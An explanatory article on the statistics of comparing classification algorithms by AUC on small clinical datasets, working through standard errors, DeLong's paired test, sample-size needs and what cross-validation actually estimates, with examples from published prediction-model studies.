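# Do small AUC gaps on one clinical dataset justify ranking classification algorithms?

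## What a table of AUCs for several algorithms says

A clinical prediction model turns what a doctor can record about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory value, into a probability that the patient has a disease now or will have a particular health outcome later. Doctors use these models to decide whom to refer for further tests, whom to watch closely and when to start treatment. Familiar examples are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX score for osteoporotic fractures. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report studies of such models.

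Many of these studies fit four or five kinds of model to a single dataset instead of committing to one method in advance. They then report each model's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, in a table. The top model often leads by one or two hundredths. Whether that lead justifies a ranking depends on what the AUC measures and what is being ranked.

### The AUC as a count of pairs

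A model gives each patient a predicted risk of the outcome. Patients who have the outcome are called events, and those who do not are called non-events. A clinic acts on these risks by picking a threshold and treating everyone above it as high-risk. The ROC curve plots the share of events above the threshold against the share of non-events wrongly placed above it, as the threshold moves from the highest risk to the lowest.

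The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this meaning to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. To calculate the area for a finite set of patients, one pairs every patient who had the event with every patient who did not, scores each pair 1 if the patient who had the event has the higher predicted risk, ½ if the risks are tied and 0 otherwise, and averages the scores.

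Suppose three events have predicted risks of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, and four non-events have risks of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Pairing each event with each non-event gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.

| | Non-event 0.60 | Non-event 0.40 | Non-event 0.20 | Non-event 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Event 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Event 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows add up to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. On the curve, as the threshold falls past the patients in order of risk, each event moves the curve up by 1/3 and each non-event moves it right by 1/4. The four strips under the curve are therefore each 1/4 wide, with heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, and their total area is also 0.75. Hanley and McNeil's example uses one reader's ratings of CT images from 51 abnormal and 58 normal patients. The 2,958 pairs score 2,642 points in total, for an AUC of 0.893.

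A model that ranks no better than chance has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every risk leaves it unchanged. This is one reason the AUC alone is not enough to judge whether a model is fit for use.

Counting pairs also shows how coarse the AUC is when events are few. In the toy example, raising the third event's risk from 0.30 to 0.45 moves it above one more non-event and increases the AUC from 0.75 to 0.83. A more realistic study might have 30 events and m non-events, which gives 30m pairs, with each event in m of them. If one event moves from below every non-event to above them all, its m pairs change from 0 to 1 and the AUC rises by m/30m = 1/30, or 0.033. The m cancels, so adding thousands of non-events would not shrink this step. A move that large is unusual for one patient, but ten events that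 each move past a tenth of the non-events raise the AUC by the same 0.033.

Machine learning researchers used to compare classifiers mostly by accuracy, the share of patients that a model classifies correctly at one threshold. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, made an early case for using the AUC instead, after running six algorithms, some in several versions, on six medical datasets. One dataset covered 113 patients after heart surgery, a quarter of whom had bled excessively. A decision tree program called C4.5 classified 71.7% of them correctly, compared with about 75% for simply declaring every patient normal. Its AUC was 0.487, slightly worse than guessing. Bradley also found that the AUC separated the algorithms more sharply than accuracy did in his statistical tests, and recommended it for studies that need a single number. For one particular application,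 however, he advised fixing the sensitivity the clinic requires and then picking the classifier with the best specificity, a qualification that later users tend to omit.

### Four algorithms and the data to test them on

Four methods turn up again and again in these tables.

Logistic regression multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability with an S-shaped function. Unless the analyst adds nonlinear terms or interactions, each additional year of age changes the log-odds of the outcome by the same amount.

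A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a sequence of yes-or-no splits ("older than 65?", "albumin below 35?"). Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced randomness into every tree, including a random selection of the predictors available at each split, so that the trees make different errors.

Gradient boosting also uses trees, usually small ones, but builds them in sequence. Each new tree fits the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees, and the procedure adds only a fraction of the new tree's predictions to that sum. XGBoost is a widely used program for this.

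A support vector machine fits the boundary between events and non-events that leaves the widest margin on either side, with a penalty for patients who fall on the wrong side. A kernel function allows the boundary to curve. The basic output is a distance from the boundary, not a probability, but this is enough to calculate the AUC, which depends only on how patients are ranked.

The analyst has to tune each of these by choosing settings such as the depth of the trees or the number of boosting rounds. For a comparison, a learning algorithm means the whole procedure that turns training data into a model, including tuning and data preparation. Its output is a fitted model, which is one prediction rule derived from a specific set of patients. For example, when a hospital applies the random forest algorithm to data from 140 of its patients, the resulting forest is a fitted model.

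Flexible methods can fit random quirks in their training data, so their AUC on those same patients overstates how well they would perform on new ones. Analysts therefore measure performance only on a test set of patients who were not used for fitting or tuning. When data are too scarce to set many patients aside, they often use cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, ten parts (folds), train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until every fold has served once as the test set, and average the ten AUCs. Because that average comes from ten fitted models rather than one, it is harder to say what it estimates. Collins and colleagues note that "validation" can refer to either the data used for tuning or the data used for measuring performance, which analysts must keep separate.

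### A typical table

*Prediction of swallowing improvement after tracheal reconstruction in patients receiving LFES-containing rehabilitation* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), from a thoracic surgery department in Guangzhou, shows the pattern well. The researchers followed 200 patients who had trouble swallowing after surgery to rebuild the windpipe. All of them received rehabilitation that included low-frequency electrical stimulation (LFES), and 126 improved. The researchers randomly split the patients into a training set (70%) and a test set (30%) and did all tuning on the training set. They then applied five fitted models to the test set.

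The paper does not give the size of the test set, but the sensitivity, specificity and predictive values it reports are consistent with 59 patients, of whom 37 improved and 22 did not. Pairing each patient who improved with each who did not gives 37 × 22 = 814 pairs, so multiplying an AUC by 814 gives the approximate number of pairs that the model ranked correctly.

| Fitted model | AUC on the test set | Pairs ranked correctly, out of 814 |
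|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.780 | 635 |
| Logistic regression | 0.765 | 623 |
| Random forest | 0.760 | 619 |
| Support vector machine | 0.722 | 588 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.636 | 518 |

The last method predicts from the outcomes of the most similar patients in the training data. XGBoost's AUC is 0.015 higher than logistic regression's, a difference of 12 pairs. Ranking a single improved patient above 12 more of the 22 unimproved patients than logistic regression did would account for the whole difference. If one unimproved patient moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUC would fall by 1/22, or 0.045, which is three times the gap.

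Because the comparison was exploratory and the sample small, Liang and colleagues treated differences in AUC as descriptive and not as evidence that one method was statistically superior. They kept logistic regression as their main model because it is easier to interpret. The main model used eight selected predictors, while the logistic regression in the table used a broader set. The main model's AUC was 0.767 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.91), and it fell to 0.673 when they dropped one predictor, the number of stimulation sessions planned. That loss of 0.094 is about six times the AUC gap between XGBoost and logistic regression.

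They go further and suggest that the more complex methods added little over logistic regression in this cohort. That may well be right, but 59 patients are a poor basis for judging whether those methods have a real advantage, and an interval as wide as 0.62 to 0.91 is consistent with both possibilities.

*Machine learning-based risk predictive models for depression in patients with diabetes*, a systematic review, covers 14 studies that built 64 models with 19 algorithms. All 14 reported identifying an optimal model, and 12 of them had tested only on data from the same source as the training data.

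### Three claims in one table

"XGBoost performed best" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the fitted XGBoost model ranks patients better than the fitted logistic regression model in the population the patients came from. It can mean that the XGBoost algorithm tends to produce better models than logistic regression when each trains on samples of this size from that population. Or it can mean that XGBoost is the better algorithm for clinical data in general. People cite the same row of a table for all three claims, though each needs quite different evidence.

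Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into nine kinds. He divided them by whether they concern one application or many, classifiers (fitted models) or learning algorithms, estimating performance or choosing between candidates, and whether data are plentiful. To show why classifiers and algorithms differ, he compared two products. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells trains a classifier once and ships it in the instrument, so it wants the best classifier. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter wants the best algorithm, because the filter will retrain on each user's mail. Similarly, a hospital that means to install one fixed model needs to compare fitted models, while one that plans to refit every year on new patients needs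 to compare algorithms.

Supporting a claim about two fitted models requires both models' predictions for the same patients. Those patients must come from the target population, must have played no part in building either model, and must be numerous enough that chance in who landed in the test set cannot explain the gap. The training data no longer matter because the models are fixed. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) describes evaluating a fitted model as easy so long as the held-out set is not too small. The Guangzhou table has the right design for this claim but too few patients.

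A claim about learning algorithms involves more sources of chance. Dietterich lists the draw of the training patients, which can change a fitted model a good deal, and the internal randomness of methods such as neural networks, which start from random weights. Random forests also vary with the random seed. The claim concerns the average AUC one would expect over many training sets of the same size. In an invented example, researchers draw five separate training samples of 140 patients and measure each resulting model on the entire population. Logistic regression gets 0.76, 0.75, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.76, and XGBoost gets 0.78, 0.73, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.72. Someone with only the first sample would have an XGBoost model that does beat their logistic regression model, 0.78 to 0.76, but would be wrong to conclude that XGBoost is the better algorithm at this sample size, since it averages 0.75 against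 0.76.

No test set, however large, can reveal the error that comes from using one particular training sample, because that requires knowing how the models vary from one training sample to another. With plenty of data, one can measure this variation directly by splitting the data into several separate training sets and a common test set, then running every algorithm on each training set. With a small dataset, one has to reuse patients through some form of cross-validation. One also has to assume that the algorithms' relative performance changes only slowly with the number of training patients, since every training set is smaller than the full dataset.

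Luo and Barber proved how little one can learn here without such assumptions. They consider any test that may run the two algorithms as often as it likes but cannot inspect how they work, a class that includes tests based on cross-validation. They also require that the test keep its false positive rate, the rate at which it declares a winner when there is none, at or below α for every possible pair of algorithms and every population. When N, the number of patients available, is large, the chance that such a test detects a true difference Δ is at most about

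α × (1 + Δ/Δmax)^(N/n)

where n is the training size that the claim is about and Δmax is the largest difference possible. If N is barely more than n, the bound cannot exceed 2α. With the usual α of 5%, even the largest possible difference would go undetected about nine times in ten. To do much better, N has to be many times n; in the Guangzhou study the ratio is 200 to 140. The theorem covers errors that one averages over single patients, whereas the AUC averages over pairs, so it applies to these tables by analogy only. And practical tests do get more power than this, by making assumptions. The result shows how much of the work those assumptions are doing.

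An algorithm's rank can also depend on the size of the dataset. Bradley attributed the poor performance of decision trees in his experiments partly to a shortage of training data, so they might have ranked differently with more patients.

For a claim about clinical data in general, each dataset counts as one observation of how the algorithms compare, however many patients it holds. Dietterich called the question of how algorithms compare across datasets perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning, and left it for future research. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) is a recent attempt to answer it. Its method takes results from many datasets and returns the smallest group of algorithms that contains the best one with high confidence. That group may well include several algorithms.

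Results across clinical datasets give little reason to expect the same algorithm to rank first each time. In Bradley's six datasets, three algorithms had the highest AUC on two each. Chalil, Therayangalath and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Machine Learning Models for Predicting 5-Year Breast Cancer*, reviewed 15 studies of survival after breast cancer, most of which used the same American cancer registry. Random forest performed best in four studies, XGBoost in another four, and random survival forest, a variant for time-to-event data, in three. Four other methods performed best in one study each.

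## The sampling error of a gap between two AUCs

A claim about two fitted models is the least demanding of the three, but many clinical studies have too few patients to support it. With both models fixed, the only source of chance is which patients ended up in the test set. A different sample from the same population would give somewhat different AUCs and a different gap. Any test of the gap has to account for this sampling variance. Maloof (2002), in *On machine learning, ROC analysis, and statistical tests of significance*, compared a test then used by machine learning researchers with one from medical decision making. The machine learning test ignored sampling variance, so its results did not extend to the population the data came from.

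### The standard error of one AUC

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for it that needs only the AUC, written θ, and the numbers of events (n₁) and non-events (n₀):

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen events both get a higher predicted risk than one randomly chosen non-event. Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen event gets a higher predicted risk than both of two randomly chosen non-events. Analysts can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the data or approximate them as Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). The approximations assume a particular shape for the distribution of risks, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes gave nearly the same standard error.

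For an AUC of 0.88 with 50 events and 28 non-events, roughly the situation in a study described below, Q₁ = 0.88/1.12 = 0.7857, Q₂ = 1.5488/1.88 = 0.8238 and θ² = 0.7744. The three terms in the numerator, 0.106, 0.554 and 1.335, add up to 1.995. Dividing by 50 × 28 = 1,400 gives 0.00142, and the square root of that, the standard error, is 0.038. (With 28 events and 50 non-events it would be 0.045, so it is about 0.04 either way.) A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 0.81 to 0.95.

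If the 1,400 pairs were independent, only the first term would matter and the standard error would be 0.009. But they are far from independent, because each event appears in 28 pairs and each non-event in 50, so one odd patient shifts many pairs. Collecting more non-events helps only up to a point, because with 50 events the standard error would still be 0.031 even if non-events were unlimited. Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients of both kinds.

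### Two models on the same patients

A standard error of 0.04 seems to rule out any conclusion about a gap of 0.02. But the gap has its own standard error, which can be much smaller:

Var(gap) = Var(AUC of A) + Var(AUC of B) − 2 × Cov(AUC of A, AUC of B)

The covariance measures how far the two AUCs rise and fall together from one test set to another. They usually do, because some patients are hard for any model. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a statistical software maker's guide, gives this reason for the correlation and warns that ignoring it inflates the standard error of the gap. If both AUCs have a standard error of 0.038 and their correlation is r, the gap has a standard error of 0.038 × √(2(1 − r)). That is 0.053 when r is 0, as it would be if each model were tested on different patients, and 0.017 when r is 0.9.

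The sampling error of the gap therefore depends on the correlation between the two AUCs. Hanley and McNeil gave a method for paired data in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), using a table that assumed the ratings had underlying normal distributions. In *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (1988), DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson estimated the correlation from the patient data without that assumption. Their test is now the usual way to compare two AUCs.

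A dataset of 15 patients from *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (Hanley and Hajian-Tilaki, 1997) shows how this works. Six patients had the event and nine did not. Each patient has two ratings from 1 to 5, which can stand in for the predictions of two models.

Each event's contribution is the share of non-events that rank below it, with ties counting half.

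| Event (patient number) | Rating A | Non-events below, of 9 | Rating B | Non-events below, of 9 | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | | 41 | | 43.5 | 2.5 |

With 54 pairs, the AUCs are 41/54 = 0.759 and 43.5/54 = 0.806, a gap of 0.046. Dividing the last column by 9 gives each event's contribution to that gap. These contributions have a variance of 0.00175 across the six events. Dividing that by 6 gives 0.00029, the part of the gap's variance that comes from sampling the events.

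The same procedure applies to the non-events, where each patient's contribution is the share of events that rank above that patient. Seven of the nine have the same share under both ratings. The share is higher under rating B for the other two, by 2/6 for patient 2 and 0.5/6 for patient 9. The variance across the nine is 0.01235, and dividing by 9 gives 0.00137. Adding the part from the events gives 0.00166, so the standard error of the gap is 0.041. The test statistic is 0.046/0.041 = 1.14, giving a P-value of 0.26.

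DeLong and colleagues' own version calculates the variances and the covariance separately, but the result is the same. Here the two AUCs have standard errors of 0.129 and 0.118. Treating them as independent would give the gap a standard error of 0.174, more than four times too large, because their correlation is about 0.95. (Fifteen patients are too few to trust the P-value, since the test relies on the gap being roughly normally distributed.)

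### When the intervals overlap

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based risk prediction model for postoperative abdominal distension after spinal surgery*, used the test for its intended purpose. They trained four models on 987 patients from one hospital in Shenzhen and tested them on another 247, of whom only 28 developed abdominal distension. Random forest had the highest AUC at 0.775 (95% confidence interval 0.650 to 0.880), followed by gradient boosting at 0.746 (0.627 to 0.854), a support vector machine at 0.737 and logistic regression at 0.723.

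| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest over gradient boosting | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.057 | 0.039 |
| Random forest over support vector machine | 0.038 | 0.030 | −0.020 to 0.096 | 0.199 |
| Random forest over logistic regression | 0.052 | 0.035 | −0.016 to 0.120 | 0.137 |
| Support vector machine over logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.013 | −0.012 to 0.039 | 0.291 |
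| Gradient boosting over logistic regression | 0.023 | 0.032 | −0.040 to 0.086 | 0.480 |
| Gradient boosting over support vector machine | 0.009 | 0.028 | −0.045 to 0.063 | 0.746 |

The interval for the gap between random forest and gradient boosting excludes zero, even though the two models' own intervals overlap almost completely. Each model's interval describes how much its AUC would vary with a new set of patients, but when both AUCs move together, the gap hardly changes. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant whatever the correlation between the AUCs. If they overlap, the difference may still be significant, so one has to test the gap itself.

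Random forest's lead of 0.029 over gradient boosting is significant while its lead of 0.052 over logistic regression is not, because the standard error is two and a half times as large for the second comparison. Random forest and gradient boosting are both tree methods, so they presumably make similar mistakes. The published intervals imply a correlation of about 0.97 between their AUCs, compared with about 0.81 between those of random forest and logistic regression. The table is consistent with a true lead over logistic regression of 0.05 or even 0.10, but also with no lead.

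The one significant result is also rather fragile. With 28 events, one patient can shift an AUC by up to 0.036, which is more than the gap. The lower limit of the interval is 0.001, and the other five comparisons did not reach significance. At the software's default cut-off, the winning random forest flagged one of the 28 events, a recall of 0.036, while gradient boosting flagged four. Wu and colleagues were right not to present the result as proof that machine learning beats regression.

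### A gap that is not significant

Juković, Stošić and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, asked how much their data could have detected, which few studies of this kind do. A chronic subdural haematoma is a slow collection of blood between the brain and its outer covering. Of 101 patients in a hospital registry in Novi Sad, Serbia, 78 had a usable outcome six months after surgery. Fifty had recovered well or had only moderate disability, and 28 had died, were severely disabled or were in a vegetative state.

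The researchers trained six classifiers on five measurements taken before surgery. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.885, logistic regression 0.881, a neural network and a support vector machine 0.879 each, a decision tree 0.871 and random forest 0.870. None of the 15 pairwise DeLong tests was significant, and the smallest P-value was 0.123, for XGBoost against random forest. The AUCs came from repeated cross-validation on the 78 patients rather than an independent test set, which creates further problems for DeLong's test.

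Power is the probability that a test will find a gap of a given size significant. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Juković and colleagues calculated that their study had 80% power to detect a gap of 0.031 between the best and the worst classifier. The gap they observed was 0.015, about half that. They concluded that they could not have distinguished the algorithms with this cohort even if the algorithms differed, and that the result was therefore not evidence of equivalence.

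The comparison most readers will care about, between XGBoost and logistic regression, is less precise than the 0.031 suggests. XGBoost's lead of 0.004 had a P-value of 0.901, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.03 and hence a detectable difference of around 0.09. XGBoost and random forest could be compared fairly precisely because their predictions were similar, but the predictions of XGBoost and logistic regression differed more. The 95% interval for XGBoost's lead over logistic regression runs from about −0.06 to 0.07, so logistic regression could be clearly better or clearly worse.

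The paper is not quite consistent on this point. Its discussion also treats the overlapping intervals as evidence that the differences are only sampling variability, and suggests that nonlinear interactions add little to discrimination. The data cannot support either claim. It is sensible to choose logistic regression because it is simpler and has not been shown to be worse, but this does not mean the algorithms are equal. The choice of predictors affected the AUC more than the choice of algorithm did. Logistic regression with three of the five predictors had an AUC of 0.903, and removing the preoperative score for everyday functioning from the five-predictor models lowered their AUCs by 0.10 to 0.16.

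An ordinary test assumes that the gap is zero and checks whether the data contradict this. With few patients they rarely do, so the lack of a significant difference in a small study does not show that two models are practically equal. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which assumes that the true gap is at least as large as some margin, in one direction or the other, and checks whether the data rule this out on both sides. With a 5% error rate on each side, they do so if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The researchers must fix the margin on clinical grounds before seeing the results.

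Suppose, for illustration, that the margin is 0.05. In the spinal surgery study, the 90% interval for the support vector machine's lead over logistic regression runs from −0.007 to 0.035, which is within the margin, so that pair passes. Gradient boosting and logistic regression fail because their interval runs from −0.030 to 0.076, even though their P-value of 0.480 looks like stronger support for "no difference" than the first pair's 0.291. XGBoost and logistic regression in the haematoma study also fail, with an interval of about −0.05 to 0.06. With a very large test set, a gap can be statistically significant and still lie well within the margin, in which case the difference is real but too small to matter.

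Someone who wants to replace a complex model with a simpler one needs only half of this, a non-inferiority test, which rules out that the simpler model is worse by more than the margin. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposed framework for detecting risks in AI systems, includes a plan for such a test, with about 500 cases for 80% power. The plan assumes an AUC near 0.80, a correlation of 0.80 between the two AUCs and events in 30% of cases. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, 500 cases are then enough for a margin of about 0.04.

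### How many patients a small gap needs

The number of patients needed to detect a given gap follows from its standard error. The figures below assume that both AUCs are close to 0.80, that 20% of patients have events, and that the test is two-sided at the 5% level with 80% power. They use Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of each AUC, then account for the correlation between the two AUCs.

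| True gap in AUC | Correlation 0.80 | Correlation 0.90 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12,200 patients (2,440 events) | 6,100 (1,220) | 3,050 (610) |
| 0.02 | 3,050 (610) | 1,530 (305) | 760 (153) |
| 0.05 | 490 (98) | 240 (49) | 120 (24) |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. Under these assumptions, more than 90% of the variance comes from the events, so a study with 60 events is effectively small even if it has thousands of patients. Demonstrating equivalence takes about as many patients as detecting a difference. With a correlation of 0.90 and a margin of 0.02, it takes roughly 1,670 patients, even if the two models are exactly equal.

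By the same method, with a correlation of 0.90, the test set in the Guangzhou swallowing study had 80% power to detect an AUC gap only if the gap was at least about 0.076. That is five times XGBoost's lead over logistic regression.

Such a calculation is hard to do reliably because researchers seldom know the correlation in advance. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), who present *powerROC*, a free web tool for planning these studies, stress that the expected difference between the AUCs is not enough to determine the sample size. If pilot data with both models' predictions exist, the tool repeatedly draws simulated test sets of the planned size from the pilot patients, runs DeLong's test on each and counts how often it is significant. In their example, which compares two models that predict hospital deaths among intensive care patients, they needed 590 patients with pilot AUCs of 0.82 and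 0.80. Without pilot data, they assumed AUCs of 0.81 and 0.78 and needed 770 patients, even though the gap was larger. By the method behind the table above, 590 patients are enough for a gap of 0.02 only if the correlation is about 0.96, while the figure of 770 for a gap of 0.03 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. The rounding of the pilot AUCs may explain some of this difference, but a study planned on the higher correlation could still easily turn out too small.

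Testing both models on the same patients divides the required number of patients by 1/(1 − r), so a correlation r of 0.90 reduces it tenfold. The reduction varies with the measure and the models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), which compares 40 pairs of language models on accuracy, pairing reduced the required number of test questions by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15. Hanley and McNeil calculated that distinguishing AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900 without pairing takes 176 events and 176 non-events for each curve, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

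### How often published claims outrun their test sets

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined how common the problem is in the neighbouring field of medical imaging. They analysed 126 papers on image classification and 221 on segmentation (outlining organs or lesions) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. More than 80% of the papers put the best result in bold to support a claim of superiority, but only 13% of the classification papers backed the claim with a significance test. The median gap between the top two methods was 0.01 in accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

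For 43 classification papers that gave enough detail, they calculated the "probability of a false claim", which is the probability, given the reported results, that the second-ranked method is actually at least as good as the first. It cannot exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method had the better reported result.

The calculation depends on how often the two methods agree. An image that both classify correctly does not help to separate them. Suppose that two methods are right on 80% and 79% of 500 images. If both are right on the same 67% of images, the first method alone is right on 65 images and the second alone on 60. That split is close to even, and the probability of a false claim is about 33%. If the accuracies stay the same but both methods are right on the same 78% of images, the split is 10 to 5 and the probability falls to about 11%.

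Papers almost never report this agreement, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it by running five types of neural network on 12 other medical imaging tasks. The median share of images that two networks both classified correctly was 67%. Using that value, and adjusting it where a paper's accuracies made it impossible, they estimated that 86% of the classification papers had a probability of a false claim above 5%, and 58% had one above 30%. The conclusion held when they used the upper or lower quartile of agreement instead. They found that a test set would need to be at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to support a gain of 0.01.

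Many of the claims in that 86% may well be true, but the papers lack the data to show it. The agreement values come from other tasks, so the figure for any individual paper is uncertain. The measure was accuracy, not AUC, so neither the 86% nor the 4,000 images applies directly to a table of AUCs. However, agreement plays roughly the same role for accuracy as the correlation does in DeLong's test.

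### What DeLong's test leaves out

DeLong's test treats the two models as fixed. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) checked its false positive rate under that condition in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*. They simulated pairs of equally good models, tested each pair on fresh patients and repeated this 20,000 times in each of several settings. The rate stayed between 4.4% and 5.4%, close to the intended 5%, even with only 50 events and 50 non-events.

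But DeLong's test covers only those two fitted models and leaves out the variation from the choice of training patients. When Chen and colleagues retrained a logistic regression model on 1,000 simulated training sets, its AUC varied between sets even with 20,000 test patients each time. They advise using a new test set for a retrained model, and they advise against DeLong's test when further retraining is planned and the aim is to measure the full variation in performance.

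DeLong's test also goes wrong when researchers use it to judge whether a new predictor improves a model. The two models are then nested, meaning that the larger one adds the new predictor to those in the smaller one, and researchers often evaluate both on the same patients they used to fit them. In simulations for *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) found that the test declared a useless predictor useful far less than 5% of the time and also missed many useful ones. A useless predictor barely changes the predictions, so the two AUCs are nearly identical, and the difference between them does not follow the normal distribution that the test assumes.

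Vickers and colleagues blamed the comparison of AUCs and recommended testing the new predictor's coefficient within the regression model, for example with a likelihood ratio test. Chen and colleagues replied that the fault was in the use of training data, not the AUC itself. Their argument is stronger, since DeLong's test behaved well in their simulations when the models were fixed and the patients were new. The likelihood ratio test can also produce too many false positives in small samples. Its false positive rate in their simulations was 10% with 30 events, 60 non-events and 16 predictors. The two tests also have different purposes. The likelihood ratio test checks whether the predictor carries any information at all, while DeLong's test checks whether the larger model, as fitted, ranks new patients better. A useful predictor can fail DeLong's test because the training set was too small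 to estimate its coefficient well.

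## What cross-validation and repeated splits measure

A claim about learning algorithms has to account for variation that DeLong's test leaves out. Most clinical studies have only one dataset, so they split it in many ways to observe this variation and report the mean and standard deviation of the resulting AUCs. The meaning of that standard deviation depends on what changed between results.

### What can change between two results

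An algorithm's AUC depends on the patients used to train the model, the patients used to test it, the random seed and the tuning run. When both groups come from one dataset, the AUC also depends on how the analyst split the data.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources on five deep learning tasks, such as classifying images and predicting which peptides bind to an immune molecule. They changed one source at a time and held the rest fixed, with 200 runs for each source that arises within training. Redrawing the data changed performance the most. Changing the random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance. Repeating the tuning produced, on average over three popular search methods, about as much variance as changing the starting weights. The total variation was about as large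 as the improvements that papers on these tasks typically reported.

They also found that repeating the cheap part of the procedure helps little. If k runs share one set of tuned settings, their errors have some correlation ρ, and the variance of their average is

σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

where σ² is the variance of a single run. As k grows, this approaches ρσ², not zero. When Bouthillier and colleagues tuned once and then changed only the starting weights, up to 100 runs were worth about two complete runs with fresh tuning, and that was on the task where this shortcut worked best.

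These were neural networks, and a random forest that averages hundreds of trees should depend less on its seed. But the seed can matter considerably in medical imaging. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Training it with five different seeds gave test AUCs from 0.916 to 0.961. A competing model with an AUC 0.02 below the best run would still score higher than three of the other four runs.

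The usual designs expose different parts of this variation.

| Design | Procedure | What the spread of its results reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Single split | Train once, test once | Nothing, since there is only one result |
| K-fold cross-validation | Test on each of K folds a model trained on the rest | Different test patients in each fold, and partly different training patients |
| Repeated K-fold | Run K-fold again with new random folds | Across runs, only how the same patients fell into folds |
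| Monte Carlo splits | Draw many separate random splits, such as 70/30 | Which of the same patients landed in each part |
| Bootstrap | Draw a training set with replacement, test on the patients it missed (about 37%) | As for Monte Carlo splits, plus how often each patient appears in training |
| Leave-pair-out | Hold out one event and one non-event, train on the rest, repeat for every such pair | No split noise, because the procedure uses every possible pair |

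None of these designs brings in a new patient. The seed and the tuning contribute to the spread only if the analyst changes the seed and repeats the tuning within each training set. (Tuning once on the whole dataset also lets test patients influence the settings, which nested cross-validation prevents.)

### The average model and the final model

After cross-validation, analysts usually train a final model on all the patients and report the cross-validated AUC as its performance. Strictly, tenfold cross-validation measures the performance of ten other models, each trained on 90% of the patients.

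Cross-validation could estimate either the final model's error on new patients or the average error of all the models that the algorithm would produce from samples of this size. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for linear regression fitted by least squares, it estimates the average more accurately than the final model's error.

Suppose two hospitals have patients with identical predictor values, but the patients' outcomes vary independently by chance. Each hospital fits a model and cross-validates it. Under the theorem's assumptions, the first hospital's result contains no more information about the true error of its own model than the second hospital's result does. This is because the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the parts of the outcomes that the regression leaves unexplained, while the true error of the final model depends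 only on its coefficients. In this kind of regression, the residuals and the coefficients are statistically independent.

The theorem covers linear regression with squared error, so it does not directly apply to the AUC of a boosted tree model. The distinction matters little when patients greatly outnumber predictors, because models trained on different samples then perform almost equally well. It matters most in small studies with many predictors.

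An algorithm's average AUC across training sets is the right measure for ranking algorithms, even though cross-validation estimates it from training sets slightly smaller than the full dataset. A hospital that plans to install one particular model needs to know that model's own AUC, and needs data from new patients to measure it.

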